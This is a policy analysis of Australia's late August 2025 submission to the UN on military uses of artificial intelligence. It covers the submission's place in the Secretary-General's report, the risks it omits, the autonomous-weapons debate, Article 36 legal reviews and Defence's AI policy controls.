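# Australia's 2025 submission to the United Nations on artificial intelligence in the military domain

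## What did the UN ask, and why is Australia's answer missing from the report?

In August 2025 Australia sent the United Nations a three-page statement, dated 7 August, of its views on military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). Australia (2025) weighs the technology's benefits and risks, outlines the country's own controls and recommends forums in which states should discuss the subject. The UN General Assembly had called for such views in December 2024 so that the Secretary-General could summarise them in a report. Australia's answer is missing from that report because the report is dated 5 June 2025, two months before the answer.

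"AI in the military domain" is the UN's phrase for all military uses of AI, from logistics and intelligence analysis to weapons. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) collected and published the replies. Its *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* notes that AI has no universally agreed definition, and loosely describes it as systems that can learn, solve problems, make predictions and take decisions at a level people associate with human intelligence. Its examples include software that supports decisions in military operations, and systems for counter-piracy and border security.

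That category also includes weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and states discuss them separately under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty. A group of governmental experts has led those talks since 2017. The group's overarching question is whether LAWS need new regulation, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Much of the argument is about international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. IHL requires armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions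 before they attack.

Until 2024, governments discussed military AI beyond lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) mostly outside the UN. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026, produced non-binding documents. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, issued in 2023, is also non-binding, and other states may endorse it. *AI in the Military Domain*, a 2025 study from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), credits the two initiatives with moving the debate beyond LAWS, although neither is universal.

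### Resolution 79/239

The UN made its request in resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject. The Netherlands and the Republic of Korea, hosts of the first two REAIM summits, had tabled the draft in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. The Assembly's record of the draft, dated 16 October 2024, lists 22 original sponsors, including the United States. Another 43 states, including Australia, signed on later.

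The committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations press release *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The full General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024. The Assembly's voting record shows 159 in favour, 2 against (North Korea and Russia) and 5 abstentions (Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia), with 27 members not voting. Australia, China and the United States all voted yes. No state moved to "no" or "abstain" between the two votes, so the slightly lower number of yes votes does not indicate a loss of support.

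The disarmament text seems to have a date as late as 24 December for budgetary reasons. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* reports that the General Assembly dealt with most of the First Committee's texts on 2 December, adopting 72 and holding five back for its budget committee. The 24 December meeting began with proposals that the Assembly had postponed for that purpose.

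In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly affirms that international law applies to military AI, including the UN Charter, IHL and international human rights law. The affirmation covers "all stages of the life cycle", which run, according to the preamble, from pre-design through testing, sale and use to decommissioning. On this reading, the law applies before a system reaches the battlefield. But the Assembly limits the affirmation to "matters governed by" international law, so it does not extend any body of law to conduct that the law did not already cover. It also does not settle how an existing rule applies to a particular system. The Secretary-General wrote in his report six months later that the affirmation is a baseline and that "important questions on how the law applies remain to be resolved".

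Most of what follows in the resolution is encouragement. The Assembly encourages states to keep assessing the implications of military AI and to convene exchanges on its responsible application, and it calls on them to share knowledge voluntarily with developing countries. Paragraphs 7 and 8 contain the firm requests, both addressed to the Secretary-General.

Australia's submission responds to paragraph 7, in which the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states on the opportunities and challenges that military AI poses to international peace and security. It also asks him to summarise those views in a "substantive report", list "existing and emerging normative proposals" (ideas for rules or principles, whether binding or not) and annex the views themselves, in time for the Assembly's next annual session. Paragraph 8 extends the invitation to international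 and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry. Neither paragraph obliges a state to reply.

Under paragraph 7, the views should also have a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), because the CCW group already covers those and the Assembly wanted the two discussions to complement each other. This wording did not exclude LAWS, and several states argued in their replies that LAWS belong in any discussion of military AI. The Secretary-General also went beyond this focus, calling machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". Australia took the instruction more literally. The second paragraph of its submission sets LAWS aside and refers to the CCW group and to Australia's contribution to an earlier UN report on such weapons.

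### The deadline and the report

UNODA sent its note to all member and observer states on 12 February 2025, with a deadline of 11 April for replies. The Secretary-General's report followed on 5 June. Australia headed its text as a response to the February note and cited the note's reference number, but dated it 7 August, almost 17 weeks after the deadline and nine weeks after the report.

The United Nations published the report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, in 2025 as document A/80/78. The Secretary-General's own text ends on page 14 of 151. Sections II to VI summarise states' submissions under headings such as opportunities and challenges, normative proposals and next steps. Section VII contains the Secretary-General's conclusions, including a recommendation that states set up a dedicated UN process. The remaining pages contain the replies, with those from states and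 the European Union in Annex I and all others in Annex II. According to the introduction, the annexes reproduce the views that UNODA received by 11 April, and the office posts later ones on its website in the original language.

Like Australia's, the submissions from the United States and Canada are missing from Annex I, though UNODA's online library holds both. Neither text is dated, but the American one cites a figure from March 2025, so it cannot be older than that. Under the rule in the introduction, their absence implies that they arrived late.

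The summary includes a warning against restrictions that would "stymie legitimate innovation", and a view that the concept of "meaningful human control" could "hamper legitimate research". Both phrases also appear in the American submission, in the same context. Another state may have used the same language in a reply that arrived on time. Or the drafters may have had the American text when they wrote the summary, in which case the cut-off was stricter for the annexes than for the summary. The introduction explicitly applies the April date only to the annexes. In either case, the summary could not have drawn on Australia's submission, because the summary is dated 5 June and the submission 7 August.

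The UN does not seem to have published a supplement for late submissions. In a letter of 13 February to civil society, scientists and industry, UNODA (2025) said that late views would go on the website and that "No addenda will be issued." That letter did not go to governments, but UNODA put the same sentence in a note to member states that year about a different resolution. The UN General Assembly's *Status of documentation for the First Committee* (2025), a list of papers already issued or still to come, also suggests that there was no supplement. The list is dated 15 August, a week after Australia's submission, and the Secretariat reissued it in September. Its only entry under military AI is A/80/78. In November the committee confirmed, in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), that it had worked from this list and a corrigendum to it.

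### Who replied in time

Thirty-one member states and the European Union met the deadline. The states include four of the five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom) and several of Australia's regional neighbours and partners, such as Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore. Russia had voted against the resolution and Iran had abstained, but both replied.

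Most of the states that sponsored the draft either missed the deadline or sent nothing, so Australia's absence from Annex I is less conspicuous than it first appears. Only 19 of the 65 sponsors appear in the annex, according to the report's contents list. Half of the 22 original sponsors are absent, including Brazil, Canada, Kenya, Türkiye and the United States.

Annex II has 18 contributions, from bodies including the International Committee of the Red Cross, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots and Microsoft. One comes from an Australian National University research project on AI and automated systems in decisions to resort to force. Academics wrote it in response to the separate invitation under paragraph 8, and it does not represent the government's position, though a hasty reader could mistake it for that because it is the only Australian entry in the contents list. According to the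 introduction, the summary covers only what states submitted, so it does not draw on this contribution.

Bruun and colleagues count 49 submissions, 31 of them from states, which matches the contents list excluding the European Union. They compare this with a similar exercise on LAWS in 2024, when 73 states replied, and infer that states have a stronger capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them. The late filings weaken that inference a little, because a government that replies after the deadline may still have a well-developed position. They do not overturn it, because adding Australia, Canada and the United States raises the count only to 34, less than half of 73.

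### What the late date changes

States had been able to read the report for two months when Australia thanked the UN for the chance to contribute to it. Australia did not acknowledge in its submission that the report was already out, or give a reason for the submission's date.

Australia's absence from the June report (A/80/78) mattered in practice because diplomats went on to use the document. In December 2025 the General Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 on the report's observations and conclusions. A delegate who prepared from the report alone would have found New Zealand's views but not Australia's.

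Australia probably lost little influence over the summary by replying late. The summary attributes no opinion to a named state, using phrases such as "several States" or "the view was expressed". A punctual Australian reply would have added support for some of those views, but readers couldn't have seen that it had. Much of what Australia wanted to convey is there anyway, because others had said it. For instance, the summary records support for legal reviews of new weapons and for an approach to governance that is "flexible, balanced, realistic and incremental", and Australia used the first three of those adjectives in August. However, Australia recommends REAIM and the Political Declaration as leading forums, while the summary lists them among many initiatives and adds a complaint that such efforts can cause fragmentation and leave out some states' views.

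Australia's submission is an official statement of its policy even though it arrived late. The government issued it in its own name in answer to a formal UN request, and UNODA keeps it in the same public library as the replies that arrived on time. Readers can cite it as Australia's 2025 position on military AI, but not as one of the views on which the Secretary-General based his report.

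## What does the submission say, and what does it leave out?

Of the submission's 13 paragraphs, two cover the benefits of military AI and one covers its risks. Australia does not discuss escalation, how much time people have to make decisions, excessive trust in machine output, nuclear weapons or how much control humans should keep, although several of its partners do.

### The benefits

Australia starts from the premise that AI is "not one technology but a suite of enabling technologies". A single rule for AI would cover both software that schedules truck repairs and software that picks targets, so it makes more sense to govern particular uses. Other states argued for this too, according to the United Nations report of June 2025. This approach requires deciding which uses need the tightest rules, and the submission doesn't say which those are. Argentina at least asked in its reply for a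 clear distinction between lethal and non-lethal uses.

Australia expects AI, "applied appropriately in concert with human judgement", to improve operational and strategic decisions, logistics, training, information management and intelligence. It also expects AI to reduce the danger to its own personnel, for example through better medical support and maintenance. The UK Government's *United Kingdom perspectives on the opportunities and challenges*, a reply to the same UN request, gives broader examples, including drones that watch over areas too risky for peacekeepers and software that helps to detect violations of arms control agreements. Those uses bear directly on international peace and security, which the General Assembly asked about, whereas most of Australia's examples benefit the armed force that owns the system.

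Australia's list of uses for AI does not include choosing and striking targets, although its forces are interested in autonomous strike weapons. In 2024 they held a naval exercise on AI and autonomy with American and British partners. *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare* (Byrne, 2026) quotes a government account that lists a "long-range loitering strike glider" among the Australian-made equipment on trial. Matilda Byrne coordinates the Australian branch of the Stop Killer Robots campaign.

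### Does better precision mean less civilian harm?

Australia's most ambitious claim concerns attacks. Australia argues that AI could improve compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL) "by enhancing precision, and thus reducing harm to civilians and civilian objects", but greater precision does not necessarily reduce harm.

Precision in the narrow sense is how close a weapon lands to its aim point. Greater precision spares civilians only if the attacker has identified the target correctly and knows who is nearby. The attacker must also use the extra accuracy to reduce harm to civilians, perhaps by choosing a smaller warhead, and not to attack targets in crowded places that were previously off limits. Finally, the number of attacks must not rise so much that it cancels out the reduction in harm from each one.

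An invented example shows how easily the gain can disappear. Suppose a force makes 100 strikes. Five hit the wrong target and kill four civilians each, and the other 95 kill an average of 0.4 bystanders each, for a total of 58 deaths (20 plus 38). If AI halves the bystander deaths, the total falls to 39. But if AI also helps the force find targets faster and so make more strikes, the gain is gone by about 149 strikes, and 200 strikes kill 78 civilians. The gain also disappears without extra strikes if hurried analysts misidentify ten targets out of 100 instead of five. Even with bystander deaths halved, the total is then 40 plus 18, or 58 again.

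IHL would not necessarily prevent this, because commanders weigh expected civilian harm against military gain for each attack separately. A long series of lawful strikes can therefore kill more civilians than a shorter series of cruder ones. Better compliance may not reduce total harm, but Australia treats the two as the same.

Greater precision does save lives if the force would have made the same strikes anyway. Better surveillance may also persuade commanders to call off an attack. The UK Government bases its version of the claim on surveillance, arguing that a more accurate picture of the area lets planners reduce the impact on civilians. This argument is stronger than Australia's because a better picture can also prevent misidentification.

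The Secretary-General also saw potential benefits for civilians, but his United Nations report raised concerns about the role of AI in "facilitating hostilities in densely populated areas". Byrne argues that AI tools increase the speed and scale of killing, citing Lavender and the Gospel, systems that Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza to generate long lists of targets. Software that proposes targets does not make weapons more accurate, so the example doesn't refute Australia's claim. But if the reports are right, the number of strikes may not stay the same when an army adopts AI.

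### The risks, and the ones Australia omits

Australia names four risks in its fifth paragraph. Military AI may affect how states behave, it complicates data management, it poses new problems for assurance (the testing and certification that justify confidence in a system), and adversaries may interfere with it or attack it. Only the first risk is about relations between states, while the other three are about whether a system works. On the first, Australia asks for "careful consideration" but doesn't say what change in behaviour it fears.

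The United Kingdom, a close ally of Australia, also set lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) aside and praised REAIM and the Political Declaration. But its list of risks is much closer than Australia's to the one in the Secretary-General's summary of states' replies.

| Issue | Summary in the United Nations report | UK Government | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Miscalculation, unintended escalation, a lower threshold for using force | Escalation or accidents that AI causes | Not discussed, beyond effects on "State behaviour" |
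| Time to decide | Less time for decisions | Much less time, and perhaps a need to respond at machine speed | Not discussed |
| Trust in outputs | Excessive trust, automation bias | Excessive confidence without a grasp of the system's flaws | Not discussed |
| Nuclear weapons | Several states stress human control | Human political control "at all times" | Not discussed |
| Human role | Many states want human control; others find the concepts too vague | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | "In concert with human judgement" |
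| Hostile interference | Cyberattacks, poisoned data | Poisoned data, corrupted hardware, interference with commands | Interference or attack |
| Bias | Bias in data and algorithms, including gender bias | A "profound" concern | "Unintended bias" |
| Proliferation | Spread to states and non-state groups | Novel weapons in the hands of states and others | Export controls |

The first three risks in the table reinforce one another. Faster operations leave people less time to check a system's output, so they are more likely to accept it. The other side sees only the resulting behaviour, which even the force responsible may struggle to explain, and could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. The UK Government suggests new communication channels between states, confidence-building measures and arms control agreements that take account of AI, but Australia suggests none of these.

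The General Assembly's instruction to focus on areas other than LAWS can explain only part of the gap. Diplomats have debated human control mainly in relation to LAWS, so Australia may have thought the subject belonged in those discussions. But software that ranks targets for an officer to approve is not a LAWS, because a person still acts before the attack. Excessive trust and lack of time matter a great deal here. An officer who has a few seconds for each target is formally in control but can check very little. Lack of space does not explain the gap either, since the British reply is only four pages long.

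Australia may also have wanted to avoid disputed terms. Some states told the UN that concepts such as "meaningful human control" are not sufficiently defined. The United Kingdom is also imprecise when it says the kind of human involvement "will vary" with the system, the environment and the context, but it calls that involvement necessary to meet its obligations under IHL. Australia mentions the human role only in its phrase about human judgement, and doesn't say what an operator would have to do.

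Australia's submission does not discuss new binding law. It refers throughout to existing obligations and recommends domestic legal reviews of new weapons. In their replies, some states preferred a legally binding framework for military AI, while others saw no need for new legal measures at present.

### The recommendations

Australia's general recommendations are about how states should talk, share information and trade, and none would restrict a particular military use of AI. Australia names its preferred forums and asks that discussions include people from diverse gender, ethnic, linguistic and socio-economic backgrounds, which it calls essential for finding and correcting unintended bias. People from a group that a system tends to misclassify may well notice problems that its designers missed. But Australia does not say how these discussions would reach the engineers who can correct a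 dataset.

Australia also wants states to share lessons, national strategies, legislation and policies, and to be transparent about military modernisation "where appropriate". Each state decides what is appropriate, so it could follow the recommendation and disclose very little.

Australia's advice on exports is more specific. It encourages states to support the multilateral export control regimes, which are groups of supplier countries that agree on which goods should need a licence. It also asks states to exchange information and case studies so that they can control technologies not yet on the lists. This advice addresses a gap, since no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that integrate AI, according to the United Nations summary. But according to the same summary, states warned against discriminatory export controls, and several did not want to impede peaceful uses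 of AI, especially in developing countries. Australia does not address the military use of civilian systems, although the Secretary-General pointed out that AI is easy to repurpose, which makes oversight harder.

### What Australia has said elsewhere

Australia covered some of the missing subjects in its 2024 submission on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The United Nations report on LAWS, document A/79/88, includes an outline of that submission and a link to the full text. The headings include "Human involvement and control", accountability, risk mitigation and proliferation. Australia therefore treats human control as relevant, at least for autonomous weapons. The outline also acknowledges "the potential benefits" of LAWS, so Australia does not regard the whole category as unacceptable.

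Foreign Minister Penny Wong went much further at the UN Security Council on 26 September 2025, seven weeks after the date of the submission. "Decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines," she said in her *Statement to the UN Security Council Open Debate* (2025). She argued that human judgement and conscience had so far constrained nuclear warfare, whereas AI has no conscience and nobody can hold it accountable. She also warned that AI in nuclear weapons and unmanned systems could lead to "escalation without warning".

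The speech fills several of the gaps in principle, but it does not define delegation. A commander who approves each strike has clearly not delegated the decision, while one who sends out a weapon to attack whatever matches a description arguably has. Many systems fall between these cases. Wong called for rules and norms without saying whether they should be binding.

Soon afterwards, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until states have eliminated the weapons. This covers more than the decision to launch, because those systems also carry the information on which leaders would act. In the preamble, the Assembly warns of shorter response times and misleading outputs. It also urges nuclear-weapon states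 to publish policies that rule out autonomous decisions to use the weapons.

Mexico led the work on the draft, A/C.1/80/L.56. Australia is not among the 16 sponsors listed in the UN General Assembly's record of it. The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). This monitoring page lists Australia among the states that explained their votes, but does not show how each state voted. The states that gave explanations did not all vote the same way. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland explained a vote in favour, while Japan said it had abstained because the text needed a better balance between the risks and opportunities of AI.

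### Does Australia accept any limits on autonomous weapons?

Campaigners say it does not. Byrne writes that the government "seems unwilling to place any limits on devastating autonomous weapons", and complains that it has never said fully autonomous weapons that target people are unacceptable. Human Rights Watch (2024) urged Australia to support an international legal requirement for meaningful human control. SafeGround, Byrne's organisation, describes the treaty it wants in *Australia and Autonomous Weapons* (2025). States would have a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, for example because no one can limit where or for how long they operate. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under certain conditions.

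The Law and Future of War Research Group told a parliamentary inquiry that Defence's AI policy had been "confused and convoluted", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. The group suggested that Defence work more actively with allies on regulating autonomous weapons.

The government holds that existing international law applies to such weapons, that no new law is needed, and that the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the right place to discuss them. According to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, Australia was one of 11 countries that opposed a pre-emptive ban in multilateral talks, including those under the CCW. In 2025 it joined a group statement that any negotiations "must take place within the framework" of the CCW and must not prejudge their outcome.

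"No limits" is an exaggeration. Australia says it will not deploy a capability that it cannot use lawfully, and IHL already prohibits attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Byrne acknowledges that Australia voted for the 2025 resolution on LAWS. Unlike New Zealand, though, Australia was not a main sponsor of the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). It has also joined talks elsewhere, and spoke for 21 states in the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

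The campaigners are right, however, that none of this sets a limit on autonomy itself. The dispute reflects two views of what is wrong with these weapons. One is that the problem is unlawful harm, in which case a machine that reliably followed IHL would be acceptable and careful legal review might be enough. The other is that it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill someone at all, however accurate it is. Wong's statement fits the second view, while Australia's diplomacy mostly fits the first.

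There is a reasonable case for the CCW as a forum. Argentina noted in its 2024 reply on LAWS that the members include the states with the most advanced technology, and a treaty without them might bind mainly countries that don't build the weapons. But the CCW group works by consensus, and SafeGround argues that a handful of states use this rule to block agreement. A preference for the CCW is also a weaker defence of Australia's conduct within it. In November 2025, according to Byrne, 44 countries told a CCW meeting that they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the expert group's draft text, and Australia did not endorse their paper.

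On 21 November 2026, states at the CCW conference in Geneva agreed to continue the talks for two more years and develop regulations by 2028, according to AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Russian opposition softened the agreement, which contains no firm commitment to restrict the weapons.

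## How does Australia say it tests and legally reviews military AI?

Australia mentions testing in only two sentences of its submission. One is the warning about assurance in its list of risks. In the other, Australia says that all its defence technologies, including AI, are subject to layers of technical, legal and doctrinal control, including testing. It doesn't describe any test or say what result a system must achieve. It says more about legal reviews. The best public source on the other layers is the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which is dated 2025 but came out in March 2026.

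### Why is AI harder to test than earlier equipment?

Test and evaluation measures whether a system performs as required in the conditions of its intended use. With artillery shells, engineers can fire a sample, record the accuracy and the share of duds, and expect the rest of the batch to perform similarly. *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026) explains why such methods work poorly for AI. Many AI systems are opaque, so engineers cannot inspect how they reach a result. They can also be brittle, performing worse when conditions differ from those in the training data. An adversary who has tampered with that data can also cause errors that tests in normal conditions would not reveal.

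A good test result can mislead even if the software works as well in the field as it did on the test range. Suppose a program recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for tanks. On a range with 100 of each, it raises 96 alerts, and only one is wrong. In a district with 20 tanks and 2,000 trucks, the same program raises 39 alerts, and more than half of them (20) are trucks.

Updates add to the testing a system needs. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 100 uses, testers need about 300 trials in a row without a failure, and the result holds only for the conditions they tested. If the supplier then retrains the model, they may have to start again, because a change that fixes one kind of error can introduce another. Goussac and Liivoja wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that armed forces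 acquire some AI more as a service than as a finished product. Suppliers also hold much of the performance data, and contracts or trade secrets can prevent the government from seeing it, even though the government has to judge the system.

Several AI tools may also feed into one another. Lauren Sanders, a specialist in the law of new weapons, told a parliamentary inquiry in March 2024 that each tool in the targeting process needs its own independent assurance. If three tools are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. The inquiry's committee concluded that Defence "will need to develop test and evaluation frameworks" for such systems, which suggests the committee considered the existing frameworks insufficient.

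### What does an Article 36 review involve?

Legal review has a firmer basis than testing because a treaty requires it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state must review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international rule that binds it, would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances" (ICRC, *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*). The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but they review weapons under their own policies.

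Reviewers check whether a treaty bans that type of weapon, as with blinding lasers. They also apply the general rules, checking for instance whether forces can direct the weapon at military targets and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. Whether an AI system is lawful often depends on how and where forces use it, so Goussac and Liivoja argue that a review should identify the conditions for lawful use, not just pass or fail the design. The tank-recognition program above might be acceptable in an empty desert but not among 2,000 trucks, unless a person checks every alert.

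The submission and the Policy Settings both depart slightly from the wording of Article 36, describing a review as establishing that use "in some, or all circumstances, is lawful". Almost any weapon is lawful in some circumstances, whereas the treaty's wording directs reviewers to the circumstances in which its use is unlawful. The difference is probably just loose drafting, and Article 36 binds Australia either way.

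Australia has undertaken not to deploy anything it cannot use lawfully. This rules out a weapon with no lawful use, but doesn't specify what should happen to a weapon that is lawful only in narrow conditions, which is probably the more common case with AI. Training, doctrine and orders then have to keep the weapon within those conditions.

Article 36 sets no timetable for repeat reviews. The Australian Department of Defence told the parliamentary inquiry that it reviews "new and materially modified" weapons before acquiring them and before using them in operations. An internal rule that Defence released under freedom of information law also covers modified weapons, and requires staff to involve Defence's lawyers at every formal decision point. A new warhead is plainly a material modification, but it is less clear whether a retrained model is one, since the software may look almost the same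 and behave quite differently. The Policy Settings contain no threshold, but instruct personnel to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity on whether a review is necessary, and at which stages.

Reviewers assess a weapon in advance, but the commander of each attack must still separately apply the IHL rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026) confuses these two duties by attributing a requirement for "informed human judgement in targeting" to Article 36.

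### How open is Australia about its reviews?

When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, but too few supported it. Each state therefore reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. The Australian Human Rights Commission told the parliamentary inquiry that the process depends on good faith and that nothing ensures compliance if a state fails to conduct a review. The committee still accepted that existing law, particularly Article 36, is adequate for AI in weapons.

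Unlike nuclear and chemical weapons, military AI is not subject to international verification. Goussac and Liivoja suggest that states can still build some confidence by explaining how they conduct reviews, even if they keep the findings secret.

By the time of its submission, Australia had hosted three expert workshops on legal reviews, in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. Experts from eight states attended the second, and government experts described their national practices at the third. All three were about autonomous weapon systems, although Australia does not mention this in the submission, which otherwise leaves such weapons out. In August 2024, Australia also gave the CCW expert group a working paper on the meetings, which UNODA lists among the group's documents.

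In its submission, Australia also welcomes UNODA's Legal Reviews Portal, a website for exchanging information about reviews, and says it has contributed to the site. The podcast Responsible Bytes links to a public Australian guide to legal reviews. Outsiders can learn about the procedure from these sources, but not whether Defence has ever rejected or restricted an AI system after a review.

### The layers of control

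Australia was using the idea of layered controls before the submission. In March 2019 it gave the CCW group a paper, *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which appears in Reaching Critical Will's list of working papers. It followed an Australian paper from 2018, according to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*. Defence later told the parliamentary inquiry that its "system of controls" combines governance, policies and procedures and applies to all technologies. On this view, people control a weapon through decisions made throughout its life, including how they design and test it, not only when they fire it.

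One layer may catch what another has missed. But if many people each look after one layer, it may be hard to say who is responsible when the whole system fails.

Defence tries to solve this in the Policy Settings. They apply to the department, the Australian Defence Force (ADF) and the Australian Submarine Agency, and cover all AI from research to decommissioning, including the most advanced general-purpose models. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, follows its own framework. Defence says the policy implements Australia's commitments under REAIM and the Political Declaration.

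The policy requires the use of AI to be lawful and the controls on it to be proportionate to the likely and potential consequences. Its use must also follow five principles: AI must be accountable, explainable, human-centric, reliable and secure, and designed to mitigate bias and harm.

Every AI capability must have an Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who is accountable for it at its current stage of the life cycle. The role passes to someone else as the capability moves, for example, from acquisition into service, and Defence must document each transfer. Before a handover, the outgoing officer must record and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the successor. Officers can delegate authority but remain accountable, and earlier officials remain accountable for the decisions they made.

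The Accountable Officer must also ensure that the system has an appropriate "control model", which describes how people and the AI interact and how human control works in operation. The policy's examples range from direct human oversight to "Machine-Machine-Teaming". The policy does not rule out any model for any use, so it doesn't require a person to approve each strike.

Other controls include testing, training, reporting and reviews after an incident. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre, set up in 2024, is responsible for developing ways to monitor compliance. Defence also uses the centre to "accelerate" its use of AI, so the same body both promotes the technology and helps oversee it. Outside Defence, parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General can examine the department's conduct.

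### Three systems under these rules

Three invented systems show how the controls differ in practice. The first is a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives on it) with automatic target recognition. The second is headquarters software that recommends targets for an officer to approve. The third predicts when helicopter parts will fail. The tests and control models in the table are illustrative because the policy does not specify any.

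| Control | Munition with target recognition | Tool that recommends targets | Maintenance predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | Required | Disputed | Not normally required |
| Testing | Recognition in realistic terrain, with decoys and civilian traffic | Quality of the recommendations, and whether officers notice bad ones | Predictions against actual failures |
| Accountable Officer and documented handovers | Required | Required | Required |
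| Possible control model | Operator supervises and can abort | Officer checks the evidence and approves | Engineer inspects the part |
| Review after an incident | After a wrong target | After a strike on bad advice | After a missed fault |

The munition is the easy case for the lawyers, who may not need to examine all of it. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that not every component of an autonomous weapon legally requires review. The lawyers could already be familiar with an airframe and warhead that are in service, but the recognition software is new and determines what the weapon hits, so the review has to cover it. If the lawyers approve the munition only for areas without civilian traffic, the handover rules matter a great deal because the receiving unit must know about that limit.

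The targeting tool is harder to classify. It injures nobody by itself, and armed forces have used planning software for decades with little concern about its legality, so on a narrow reading it is not a weapon, means or method of warfare. But if it wrongly lists civilians as fighters, it can lead to unlawful attacks with any weapon the officer chooses. Damian Copeland, an Australian specialist in weapons reviews, favours a functional approach, in which reviewers ask what a system does and whether international law regulates that function. Under this approach, the tool would be subject to review.

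Goussac and Liivoja find another legal basis in Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions. It requires states to respect IHL and ensure respect for it, which in their view includes taking reasonable steps to prevent violations. That duty isn't limited to weapons or to the period before deployment. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* also argues that controls on decision-support tools should satisfy legal review and go beyond it.

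The functional approach suits the risk better because one tool can influence thousands of attacks. But neither the treaty nor the Policy Settings clearly require it. The Policy Settings' specific rule on legal advice covers AI "in a weapon system", which might not include software on a headquarters server. Personnel must still consider any legal obligations that apply, and Defence can choose to conduct a full review. Defence could resolve the uncertainty by stating in writing that it will do so for targeting tools.

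Article 36 weapons reviews do not normally cover a system that predicts helicopter maintenance, though engineers can check its forecasts against repair records. Its errors can still range from wasting a part on a false alarm to missing a fault that causes a crash. Proportionate controls therefore have to reflect the consequences of errors as well as whether the system is part of a weapon.

### Is the policy too thin, or too strict?

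*Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time*, published in The Conversation on 25 March 2026, welcomes the policy but compares it to "a statement of intent". The policy contains no explanation of how Defence will test AI, and little on resourcing, monitoring or reporting. The United Kingdom, by contrast, issued a directive on dependable AI in 2024, appointed responsible AI officers across its Ministry of Defence and published a progress report in 2025.

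The criticism is fair. Defence may have good reasons to keep test results secret, but it could publish its general methods, or say how many systems it has assessed, without revealing much to an adversary. The article slightly overstates how much the policy's commitment to Article 36 reviews distinguishes it from other countries' policies, because the treaty and Defence's internal rules already required Australia to conduct them.

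The June article in The Strategist goes further and argues that Australia is adopting AI faster than it can govern it. Its evidence is mainly spending figures, such as the A$425 billion Australia plans to invest in military capability by 2035–36. That figure covers far more than AI, so it shows the scale of the build-up but doesn't measure the gap in governance. The article also doesn't discuss the Policy Settings, which already address part of the problem.

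The proposals are more useful than the figures. Turillazzi's policy brief in *Artificial Intelligence in the Australian Defence Forces* recommends a minimum assurance package for AI that supports intelligence, planning or targeting. The software would have a "slow mode" for crises, which would require stronger evidence and show uncertainty. It would record the model version and assumptions behind important outputs, and teams would regularly try to make it fail. An auditor could check these measures, unlike most of the Policy Settings.

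An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes an officer who receives a target from an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. The officer has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, of which the legal adviser has 30. If the model is well calibrated for that place and that enemy, about six in 100 recommendations with that score are wrong, but the officer has no time to check the calibration.

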